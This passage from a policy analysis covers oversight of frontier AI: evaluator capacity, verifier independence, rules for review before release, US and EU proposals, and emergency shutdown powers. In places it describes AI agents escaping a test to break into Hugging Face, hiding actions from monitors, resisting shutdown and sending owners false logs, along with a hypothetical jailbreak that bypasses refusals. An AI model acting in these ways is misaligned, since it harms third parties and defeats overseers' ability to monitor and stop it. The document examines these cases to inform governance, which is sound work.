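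If each model also needs two checks during training and one before internal use, and each check takes a team two weeks, the work per model doubles from six team-weeks to twelve.

| Work required, in team-weeks (192 available) | 12 models a year | 25 models a year |
|---|---|---|
| Review before release only | 72 | 150 |
| Review before release, plus three earlier checks | 144 | 300 |

With the earlier checks, the four teams could cover only 16 models a year. Covering 25 would take seven teams, or 35 evaluators, more than CAISI's entire staff in July.

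Even these figures are optimistic, because they exclude time for building new tests or investigating incidents and hold only if companies space their releases evenly. If eight models were ready in the same week, four would have to wait six weeks for a team. Some models that never reach the public, such as GPT-6.1 Astra and the prototype that attacked Hugging Face, also need checks.

AISI's record is another reason for caution. It evaluated about 15 models a year up to the end of 2025 with far more than twenty people, though many of them also do research and may test the same model several times. Computing costs also matter, and AISI warned in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

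Rasser proposes a 30-day review that would run largely in parallel with the developer's own testing. That would raise the annual total from 32 to about 45, but give evaluators less time to draw out a model's full abilities. Adding teams seems better than making them work faster, because it would cost little compared with training a frontier model.

A legal requirement to evaluate models can have almost no effect if there are too few evaluators. In June OpenAI proposed a compulsory CAISI evaluation before release, with a deadline after which a developer could release its model anyway. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that such a requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". Congress could therefore weaken the law by cutting CAISI's budget, and a developer could weaken it by submitting several models at once.

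### Who chooses and pays the verifier

Safety claims about AI "rely entirely" on tests by the companies or by vendors they select, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). This leaves out testing by AISI and CAISI, but it describes the private market well. A verifier that wants its contract renewed has a reason to be lenient, and that reason is stronger when certification brings legal protection. An early draft of SB 813, for example, would have given developers of certified models a defence against some injury lawsuits.

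Rasser lists having several competing evaluators as one safeguard against capture, in which an overseer gradually comes to serve the companies it oversees. Competition gives a regulator replacements for a bad evaluator, and a second team may notice what the first one missed. But if developers choose their own evaluator, competition rewards the most lenient one. American banking had this problem even with public regulators. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal form and so moved from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded by fees from the firms it supervised and had a reputation for leniency. Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision after the financial crisis.

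The best evidence for a remedy comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. Economists led by Esther Duflo ran a two-year experiment that randomly assigned auditors to some factories. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone would recheck a sample of their readings. They were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the legal limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

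AI evaluators can't expect quite the same result, because rechecking a chimney's emissions is far easier than rechecking a model's tendency to deceive. But a regulator could copy the design by assigning verifiers itself, charging every developer a compulsory fee, and having its own staff repeat some of the tests. The federation's proposed clearinghouse is similar in that it would handle both accreditation and funding.

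Khan suggests that with only about five frontier laboratories, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private market built from nothing. Government assessors would not depend on developers' money, but CAISI's experience over the year suggests they may not be independent of politicians. A mixture of assigned private verifiers and a public team therefore looks safer. If a president silenced the public team, the private verifiers could still publish their own findings, provided the law allowed it.

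None of these arrangements creates more experts, and the same few people keep moving between companies, governments and think tanks. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the three leaders of the California Report, now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on *Trust but Verify*, now works at OpenAI. In Britain, a House of Commons committee objected when Matt Clifford took a senior role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funder that does not oversee AI companies. These moves don't show that anyone softened a finding, but people may be reluctant to offend a likely future employer. A waiting period like the one for senior bank examiners would help, though a long one would discourage good candidates from becoming evaluators.

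Developers can also influence how evaluators measure danger. OpenAI's proposal would have CAISI develop its test methods with the companies it tests. Evaluators need technical advice from the companies, but they could take it in public and keep the final test questions secret.

Rasser's other safeguards include fixed terms for leaders, mandatory publication of findings, and funding from Congress instead of industry fees. A fixed term might have protected Burns, but only if the law also limited the president's power to dismiss him. The Supreme Court has been hostile to such limits. In 2020 it struck down one that protected the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, so a similar rule for the head of a powerful AI agency might not survive. A fixed term also would not stop informal pressure on staff.

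A legal duty to publish by a set date would have made June's ban on assessments much harder to impose. Such a duty can't stop managers from softening a report before publication or choosing easy tests. Publishing the limits and tests agreed in advance would help with both problems, as long as evaluators could withhold dangerous details.

Rasser is right that an overseer shouldn't depend on fees from the companies it examines if those companies can take their business elsewhere. A compulsory levy is less dangerous, because a developer can't withhold it after a bad report. Money from Congress avoids dependence on developers but leaves the overseer dependent on whoever controls the next budget, and the amount can be small, as CAISI's $10 million shows. Multiyear funding would protect the overseer from sudden cuts, although a later Congress could still repeal that funding.

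## What a regulator may do with the findings before release

Even a well-funded, independent overseer will achieve little if developers can ignore its findings, as OpenAI could with AISI's results on GPT-6 Astra. A legislature can attach one of four rules to a review before release, listed here from weakest to strongest:

- Publication: the overseer publishes its findings, and the developer decides what to do.
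- Deadline: the developer must submit the model for review, but may release it once a fixed period has passed.
- Blocking: the developer may release the model unless the regulator forbids it.
- Approval: the developer may not release the model until the regulator agrees.

### One late review under four rules

Suppose a developer submits a finished model on 1 March and plans to release it on 31 March. In the last week of March, evaluators see signs that the model can break into company networks on its own. They need until 10 April to be sure.

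| Rule | 31 March | 10 April, if the danger is real | 10 April, if it was a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | The developer releases the model | The public learns of the danger after ten days of use | No time lost |
| Deadline | The period ends and the developer releases the model | The developer hears the result and may ignore it | No time lost |
| Blocking | The regulator must decide on incomplete evidence | The model is still unreleased only if the regulator blocked it | Ten days lost if the regulator blocked it |
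| Approval | The model stays unreleased | The regulator refuses approval | Ten days lost |

The deadline rule has much the same result as publication, though it at least guarantees that evaluators see the model. Under the blocking rule, the regulator can hold the model back if the law requires only reasonable suspicion, but the developer releases it if the law requires a confirmed finding.

Requiring approval handles this case best, but it gives officials an incentive to be too cautious. They can expect a public inquiry if they approve a dangerous model, while few people will hear about a harmless model they delayed too long.

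American drug law has included both of the stronger rules. Under a 1938 act, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had no proof of that danger, but she could reject the application as incomplete, and each new submission restarted the 60-day period. She kept asking for more data until evidence of the birth defects arrived from Europe. Congress switched to an approval rule in 1962.

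Kelsey's success shows that a blocking rule can work if the review period starts only when the evaluators have everything they need, but it also depended on one reviewer's stubbornness. For a hosted model, a good compromise would be a blocking rule with that condition, plus one extension if the regulator gives written reasons, because the developer can still close access if the regulator misses something. For open weights, requiring approval seems better, since nobody can undo a mistaken release.

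### The June 2026 executive order and the practice since

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on reviewing frontier models before release. Companies could give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models, but the government gained no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The review could begin up to 30 days before release. Rasser notes that the order expressly disclaimed compulsory licensing. On paper, the order is weaker than the deadline rule because a company can decline to take part.

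Ten days later, the administration used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models. After that, any company asked to undergo a voluntary review would have had reason to feel pressured to agree.

In early July, the US government was negotiating voluntary release standards with AI companies, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). At the end of the month, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed as open questions the review process, the definition of a frontier model and whether the scheme was truly voluntary. The administration met its 1 August deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). It had still not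 published the framework in September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Hashim and colleagues argue that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise current practice. If they are right, the administration moved from voluntary review to something close to approval in six months, without a new law. Outsiders can't easily check this while the framework is secret.

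A statute could give companies protections that informal approval lacks, such as a published test to prepare for, a binding deadline and a written decision they can challenge in court. A company that opposes a licensing law should compare it with informal approval, because an unregulated market is no longer the realistic alternative.

### The European Union's powers

The EU AI Act requires no approval for general-purpose models. A developer that has signed the code of practice must normally give the AI Office a report on a model's risks by the day of release, and the office can then evaluate the model itself.

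Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand access to models, require developers to reduce risks, and impose fines. Under Article 93 of the act, it can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may first open a "structured dialogue" with the developer and can make any commitments offered there binding. Developers of models that were on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

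This amounts to a blocking power, but officials will mostly use it after release, because the act guarantees them no time with the model beforehand. In the example above, the AI Office might receive the developer's report on 31 March and only then begin its own work. The EU has a clearer legal power over releases than the American government has, but it uses that power later than American officials would under the main bills in Congress.

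### Three bills in Congress

The revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ on who does the testing, whether models must meet a federal standard, and what happens if nobody reaches a decision.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The government could block a model, but Hashim and colleagues note that the bill sets no binding federal safety standards. Independent verification organisations would do the testing. Under the bill's July version, the regulator would license these organisations, and the penalty would be up to $1 million per violation per day (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026). If the revised bill keeps that penalty, a 30-day violation could cost a developer up to $30 million, compared with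 a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the companies, and models would have to meet government standards. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The sponsors also promise civil penalties and describe the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

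This is the most thorough of the three bills. Emergency halting orders would be available almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, that would be September 2028. At its 2026 pace, Anthropic alone would release about nine more models before then.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It requires approval before release but, like the FRONTIER Act, relies on independent verification organisations. Requiring approval makes it even more important for the regulator to assign the verifiers, because a developer that loses sales every day it waits would choose a fast verifier.

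An earlier Senate bill, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would forbid a developer to release a model, including as open weights, unless the developer took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. Because the ban depends on taking part, a bad result would not by itself stop a release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the minimum fine of $1 million a day as high enough to hurt even the largest companies. That seems doubtful, since the fine comes to $365 million over a year, less than 2% of the total for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue.

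Some federal proposals would give the federal government power over releases in exchange for limiting the states' power. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Khan warns that such a trade could leave a gap in oversight, because Congress can cancel a state law in a day, while a federal regulator needs years to develop its tests. The SAFE AI Act and the other two main bills would not create this gap, because none of them overrides stronger state laws.

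### Anthropic's October draft

In June Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse deployments that failed. The bill the company circulated to lawmakers in October was much weaker. Under the leaked text, as described by Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, developers would need outside evaluators, but evaluators could certify themselves. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case.

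The court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model available.

In the late review above, the department would have to reach a judge before 31 March with half-finished evidence. It would probably lose.

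There is still a good case for involving the courts, and after June Anthropic had more reason than most to want them involved. A better version would let the regulator block a release immediately for perhaps 14 days, then require it to persuade a court to extend the block. The court should weigh the harm of blocking the release against the harm of allowing it.

The draft would also override the state frontier laws and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so Congress would have to pass another act to tighten the rules later. Hashim does say the draft has better provisions than the July FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the language on state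 laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Amodei's November outline, which includes government power over the pace of development, is closer to the company's June position.

### California's November recommendations

California's plan would replace company-written standards with state ones. The governor says the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. Four outside experts advised on the report, including Gillian Hadfield, who studies legal systems for AI, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office.

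The governor's office lists an emergency shutdown power and a power to cap automated AI research, but no veto over ordinary releases. A company that released a model in breach of the standards would presumably break the law, so the standards might work like a veto. But an official would have to enforce them before the release date, and legislators should name that official in the bill.

| Regime | Review before release | Power to stop a release | Status in early December 2026 |
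|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Voluntary, up to 30 days | None in the order; reportedly close to approval in practice | In effect |
| OpenAI's June proposal | Compulsory, with a deadline | None | Proposal |
| EU AI Act | By the developer; officials may add their own | Restrict, withdraw or recall | Enforceable since 2 August |
| Anthropic's October draft | By self-certified evaluators | Only through a court | Leaked draft |
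| California's November plan | Independent testing against state standards | No general veto listed | Recommendations |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | By independent verification organisations | Regulator can block | Proposal |
| SAFE AI Act | By government evaluators, against federal standards | Commerce Secretary can block | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | By independent verification organisations | No release without approval | Introduced |

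### Rasser's graded remedies

A regulator that can only allow or forbid a release will hesitate to act on a moderate problem. Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, proposes four levels of response instead. A new federal agency built around CAISI would apply them and also run the 30-day review.

Suppose this agency reviews a hosted model and finds a way of phrasing requests that gets past the model's refusals on hacking. An expert needed nine hours to discover it. With this method, the model took over a simulated company network in 3 of 20 attempts. An attacker can keep trying, and at a 15% success rate, 20 independent attempts give a 96% chance of at least one success.

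| What the agency finds | Rasser's remedy | When the invented finding would fit |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring | The method works only on simple tasks, and the developer can fix it |
| A moderate increase in what criminals can do | Conditional release, narrower access and more logging | The model speeds up parts of an attack but can't complete one |
| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that people can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and required repairs | The finding as described |
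| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review | Someone is already using the method against hospitals |

The agency would therefore restrict the model, perhaps to vetted security companies, while the developer repaired its safeguards. The evaluators would then attack the new version. If several experts failed to bypass the safeguards in a week, the agency could allow a general release with monitoring. The developer would lose some sales but not the whole launch, which would give it a reason to cooperate.

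Rasser places the burden of proof on the government. A restriction would need an independently validated finding and a written decision, and it would lapse if the agency missed a deadline. For acute threats, the agency could start a 72-hour emergency review, issue a temporary order and then take up to 30 days to write its full decision. Rasser argues that 72 hours is enough because the staff would be checking one specific claim against results they already had from the ordinary review.

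This procedure would work well for the late review if the agency judged the threat acute. The agency could open an emergency review on 28 March, restrict the model on 31 March and have until 30 April to finish. The evaluators would need only until 10 April.

Rasser's plan sets no numerical boundary between moderate and high-risk findings, although a company's launch may depend on it, so companies and officials would argue over nearly every case. The plan's milder remedies also assume a hosted model. For an open-weight model, the agency would mostly have to choose between allowing and forbidding publication.

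### Delay and foreign rivals

Opponents of a mandatory review argue that it would slow American companies while Chinese ones catch up. Rasser shares the concern about China but thinks a planned 30-day review, which companies can schedule and budget for, costs less than the sudden shutdowns that may happen without one.

Rasser's hope of running the review mostly alongside the company's own testing is somewhat optimistic. Evaluators can do much of their work on earlier checkpoints, but they also have to test the finished version, which the company will want to start selling. A delay of one or two weeks seems more realistic than none. In May, the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett suggested following the FDA's example, which could easily lengthen the delay. The FDA aims to decide on an ordinary new drug in about ten months, and an AI company may have replaced the model under review by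 then.

A short delay in public release would cost the company revenue but need not slow its research, because staff could keep using the model internally. The SAFE AI Act, however, also requires tests before internal use, so a slow review could hold up research.

Rasser also hopes that a rigorous review will help American companies sell abroad, and cites FedRAMP, the federal security approval for cloud services, as a precedent. FedRAMP spared agencies duplicate work by letting them reuse an existing approval, but getting approved often took a company a year or more and could cost over a million dollars. An AI review would need firm deadlines to avoid the same result.

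None of the American rules would stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a dangerous model, which seriously limits what approval can achieve, especially for open weights. The rules are still useful because the first model to reach a dangerous ability will probably be American, and even a few months would give software companies time to repair the flaws it can exploit.

### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

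David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, thinks leading companies want regulation because it will burden their competitors. In an October 2025 post on X, he accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture and blamed it for state rules that hurt start-ups. He also called Amodei's November 2026 plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

The charge has some merit. A large company already has lawyers, a security team and contacts in Washington, while a new one has to acquire them. OpenAI's June proposal is meant to protect start-ups, but Khan observes that its audits and evaluations would still make it more expensive for any company to enter the frontier group. Khan adds that the effect depends on where Congress sets the threshold and who pays, neither of which the proposal settles. Anthropic's October draft is also good evidence that a company will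 write a safety bill to serve its own interests.

But that draft made it harder for the government to block a model, whereas Sacks complains about rules that are too strict. Strict rules would also bind Anthropic early, because it has some of the strongest models. A 60-to-90-day wait before using a new model for research would give its competitors time to catch up.

The direct cost of a review should not keep many companies out. Even a $5 million review would add only about 2% to the roughly $235 million that 10^26 operations cost at August's prices. Waiting is a greater burden, since a month's delay can leave a start-up with a single product out of money while barely affecting Google. The regulator could reduce both burdens by charging fees in proportion to revenue and reviewing a company's first model without a queue.

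Secrecy helps incumbents more than either cost does. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a left-right coalition has demanded that the White House publish its review framework, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A new company can't prepare for a test that only its larger competitors have read. Sacks's concern about start-ups is therefore a strong argument for the administration he advises to publish its rules.

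### Standards the science cannot yet support

Regulators, like embedded evaluators, lack settled ways to measure loss of control. Khan notes that OpenAI's proposal never defines "severe risk", though several of its duties depend on the term. Such gaps can last a long time. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, officials had not settled which incidents companies must report.

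Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that writing the perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". He prefers a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. That helps when rules go out of date, but private verifiers can't measure loss of control any better than public ones. Judging verifiers by results also works poorly when the result that exposes a bad one is a catastrophe.

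Weak safety science is a bigger problem for an approval rule than for a blocking rule. Under an approval rule, the developer has to show that its model is safe. If nobody knows how to show that, the regulator must either refuse every advanced model or approve models based on paperwork alone. Under a blocking rule, the regulator has to show that a model is dangerous, which is often possible without a complete theory of safety. For example, an agent that takes over a well-defended test network has demonstrated a dangerous ability, even if nobody knows why it did so.

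A blocking rule is weak against hidden faults because it lets through models that have them. People who think such faults are likely and could be catastrophic will reasonably prefer requiring approval even now, and accept that it may stop some safe models. The choice depends largely on how likely and how serious hidden faults are thought to be. A legislature could also set different rules for different dangers. It could set firm limits for cyber and biological abilities and, for loss of control, require a written judgement that the regulator must explain and revise as methods improve.

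### Limits on the government's authority

A president probably can't create a compulsory review alone, but Congress can by passing a law. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response*, discussed why the executive branch lacks clear legal authority to require vetting before release. The Supreme Court's February decision against the administration's emergency tariffs makes it riskier still to rely on a broad reading of old statutes.

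A regulator can't override the First Amendment, and requiring approval before release looks rather like requiring a licence to publish. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that encryption source code was speech and that the government's export licensing rules violated the author's rights. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code can be speech, but it let the government restrict a DVD-unlocking program because of what the program did.

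Model weights seem closer to the DVD program, since nobody reads them to learn the author's opinion. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech. No court has settled how these principles apply to a frontier model. A rule that blocks models for their measured ability to hack should be much easier to defend than one that lets officials block a model for spreading misinformation.

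Procedure also affects whether a rule would survive in court. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court allowed a licensing system only if the censor decided quickly, went to court to uphold a ban and carried the burden of proof there. If judges applied the same test to AI, a rule that let a regulator block a release would have the best chance of surviving if it set a short deadline and provided for prompt court review. A rule that required the regulator's approval but set no deadline for the decision would have the worst chance.

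The safety argument for requiring approval before release is strongest for open-weight models, but so is the developer's claim to be publishing something, because it posts the weights for anyone to study. Congress could reduce the legal risk by requiring approval only for open models that exceed a measured danger threshold, and by giving the developer a court hearing within weeks of a refusal.

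## How emergency shutdown orders work and where they fail

Officials need a way to stop a model that is already running, because a power to block releases doesn't help when a danger appears after release or in a model the developer never meant to release. Members of the House introduced two bills on 23 July 2026 that would let officials order a shutdown. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would give this power to the Department of Homeland Security, and section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give it to the Commerce Department. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced this version of the FRONTIER Act, and BillTrack50 lists three sponsors from each party, including Trahan. The sponsors have since revised the bill, so the details of section 8 below come from the July version.

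### From the trigger to the restart

| Step | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can receive an order | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from covered AI that they offer to others | Any developer that has trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 operations |
| Trigger | A "covered incident" has occurred | A catastrophic risk is present or impending |
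| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| What the order can stop | Particular accounts, all user access, or the running model | Development, deployment or internal use, in whole or in part |
| Verification | The company confirms, then the government audits or inspects | No procedure |
| First appeal | Within 48 hours, with an answer in 5 days | Within 10 days, with an answer in 30 days |
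| Court review | Petition within 60 days | Only after a final order, except for constitutional claims |
| Expiry | None | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one, which the Secretary can renew |
| Maximum penalty for disobeying | $20 million a day | $10 million a day, and up to 10 years in prison if wilful |

The bill Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives lists four kinds of covered incident. In the first, a model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down. In the second, it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. In the third, it does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. In the fourth, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario, it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Section 8 takes its definition of catastrophic risk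 almost unchanged from California's SB 53, including the threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

Each trigger misses cases that the other covers. Suppose a company finds that an agent has been hiding its actions from a monitor but has harmed nobody. The Kill Switch Act would allow an order, while section 8 probably would not. Suppose instead that an examiner discovers a reliable way to get working instructions for a biological weapon out of a popular model, and nobody has used it yet. Section 8 would allow an order that day, but under the Kill Switch Act the government would have to wait until something happened.

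Officials also need to learn of the danger in time. The Kill Switch Act's 15-day reporting deadline is far too long for an emergency power. The FRONTIER Act is faster for the largest developers. The verification organisation that examines each of them must alert the Secretary within 72 hours of concluding that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

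The Secretary of Homeland Security would issue an order through the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary of Commerce would have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, who could not veto the order. A preliminary determination would be enough for a provisional order. The Secretary would normally have to warn the developer first and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this if the danger were too immediate.

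Section 8 is broader than the Kill Switch Act. It covers training, which the Act does not, and it would apply to a laboratory with no revenue. An order would also cover modified versions of the model and any later model trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid the order by renaming or distilling the model. The order binds anyone who knows of it and helps the developer continue the forbidden activity, which could include a cloud company. Neither bill would do much about an open-weight model that other people have already downloaded.

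The Kill Switch Act has better provisions for carrying out the order. It would require companies to maintain the technical means to stop their models, while section 8 assumes they have them. After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, tell users how the order affects them, and confirm that it has complied. The government would then check, by inspection if necessary. Preserving the weights seems especially useful, because investigators will want to know why the model misbehaved, and a company facing lawsuits may not want them to find out.

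An appeal would not suspend the order under either bill. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have five days to answer a company's petition, and a petition left unanswered would count as refused. Section 8 provides a hearing at which the government must justify the order, but the Commerce Department runs it. Until the Secretary made a provisional order final, courts could hear only claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. The Secretary could therefore shut down a model for 45 days, then let the provisional order expire without any court deciding whether the evidence supported it.

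The Kill Switch Act has no rule for ending a shutdown. A company may ask for reconsideration only in the first 48 hours, so one that repaired its model in the third week would have no set procedure for asking to restart it. Under section 8, by contrast, the order must state the conditions for lifting it. The Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the danger has passed, and must answer a request within 14 days. A provisional order and a final one could together last 135 days, after which the Secretary would need a new finding based on the facts at that time.

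The fines in both bills are large, but perhaps not large enough to make companies obey. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day. If half of that depends on one model, ignoring an order under the Kill Switch Act would bring in about $27 million a day and cost at most $20 million. The government could still ask a court to intervene. Section 8's prison terms would probably worry executives more than either fine.

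### The exclusion for tests

SiliconANGLE's *Lawmakers call for a ‘kill switch’ after rogue AI causes alarm* (2026) linked the Kill Switch Act to the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had admitted two days earlier. The attack explains much of the attention the bill received, but it can't have prompted the drafting, because the bill's text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face told anyone about the intrusion.

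That date may also explain why the bill applies so poorly to the attack. The bill excludes red-teaming and other structured testing, and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that Hugging Face's servers were outside OpenAI's control. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that the phrase covers the whole run. The attack killed nobody and probably did much less than $100 million in damage, so the government would have to classify it as a loss-of-control scenario, and the bill's definition of that term contains the same exclusion.

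Even if a court had agreed with the government, the reporting deadline would have been too long. If OpenAI's staff had treated the 27 June alert as a covered incident, their report would have been due on 12 July, the day after agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI did not connect its models to the intrusion until 20 July, so officials would not have known before then which company to send an order to. An order after that date could have stopped any remaining runs, but the agents had finished with Hugging Face a week earlier.

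A clear advantage of Section 8 is that it has no general exclusion for tests. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, says developers would have to report an escape from a test environment as a loss of control, even if it did no harm. It also notes that the government could still act only on very large dangers. To stop OpenAI's tests in early July, the Secretary would have had to foresee a billion dollars of damage from agents that were trying to cheat in an exam, and few officials would have signed such a finding.

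The Kill Switch Act's exclusion has a sensible purpose, since evaluators deliberately provoke bad behaviour and their tests should not trigger a federal emergency each time they succeed. Congress could keep the exclusion but have it stop applying once a model accesses a system whose owner has not agreed to take part in the test.

### The levels at which someone can stop a model

An order also has to reach the person who can carry it out. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides the possible interventions into levels, from the physical equipment up to the software that lets a model act online. Each level may belong to a company other than the one that built the model. The table below applies this approach to five levels.

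| Level | Who usually controls it | What the action stops | What else may stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Developer or cloud provider | One customer or agent | That customer's legitimate work |
| Hosted service | Developer | The model for everyone who reaches it through the developer | Every product that depends on the model |
| Network | Internet providers and data-centre operators | Traffic to and from chosen addresses | Other services that share those addresses or connections |
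| Chip | Data-centre operator or cloud provider | Calculations on chosen processors | Other jobs on the same processors |
| Data centre | Operator, or the electricity utility | Everything in the building | Every other tenant's services |

Interventions lower in the table tend to cause more collateral damage, but Feldgoise and colleagues stress that each level has narrow and broad options. For example, a network operator can block one address or cut many connections, and a data-centre operator can disconnect one chip or the entire site.

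The right level of shutdown depends on the incident. If a criminal is using a hosted model to write malicious software, the developer can close the account without affecting other customers. An agent that has escaped without its developer's knowledge is much harder to stop because it may be running in several places under stolen credentials, and several companies may have to act at nearly the same time. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) makes a similar point about powerful systems in general, which run across many computers and so have no single off switch.

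Feldgoise and colleagues advise officials to ask, before giving an order, where the incident is coming from, what least disruptive action would stop it, who controls that action and how to contact them, and how anyone will verify that it worked. On 16 July, nobody in government could have answered even the first question about the attack on Hugging Face. An agency could prepare some answers in advance, for example by keeping a list of people at each cloud company who can act at any hour.

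The two bills are aimed at developers, so they mostly work at the top two levels. If a developer rents its computers or has licensed the model to someone else, an order addressed to the developer may not cover the computers running the model.

### Cutting the electricity

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University study by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), concluded that neither federal nor state officials could turn off the power both quickly and lawfully, although people often assume the government could do so as a last resort.

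Colgan and colleagues describe six escalating responses. The first three are detecting the problem, revoking the agent's credentials and shutting down the model. If those fail, the data-centre operator can close the site, or the government can try to compel internet companies to disconnect it. Cutting the grid connection comes last because it is the least precise and most expensive response. It would be needed only if the developer can't or won't act, the agent has compromised the systems that should stop it, or nobody can agree in time that the situation is serious enough. The researchers add that a capable agent would try to cause these failures, for instance by deceiving the people who could order a shutdown.

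Their main scenario involves a moderately dangerous agent running on computers that officials can find. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, retrains it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a shared data centre. The original developer has no control over the retrained agent or its hardware. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials for itself, starts extracting money disguised as consulting fees, and sends its owner false logs that show nothing wrong.

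Neither bill deals well with this scenario. The mid-sized firm probably earns too little from AI for the Kill Switch Act to apply to it, and it hasn't trained a frontier model, so it isn't a frontier developer under section 8. The government could send an order to the original developer, but the developer can't stop the agent. The government might argue under section 8 that the firm and the data centre are helping the developer deploy a forbidden model, but it would be making that argument for the first time during an emergency.

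Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it. This is a little unfair to the Kill Switch Act, which requires a working shutdown capability and an inspection afterwards, but the criticism holds for everything below the level of the developer.

The study identifies five ways an order to cut the power could fail. They include the difficulty of locating the agent, on-site backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. The agent is hard to locate because running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so many smaller and less conspicuous sites could host an agent that only a few sites could have produced.

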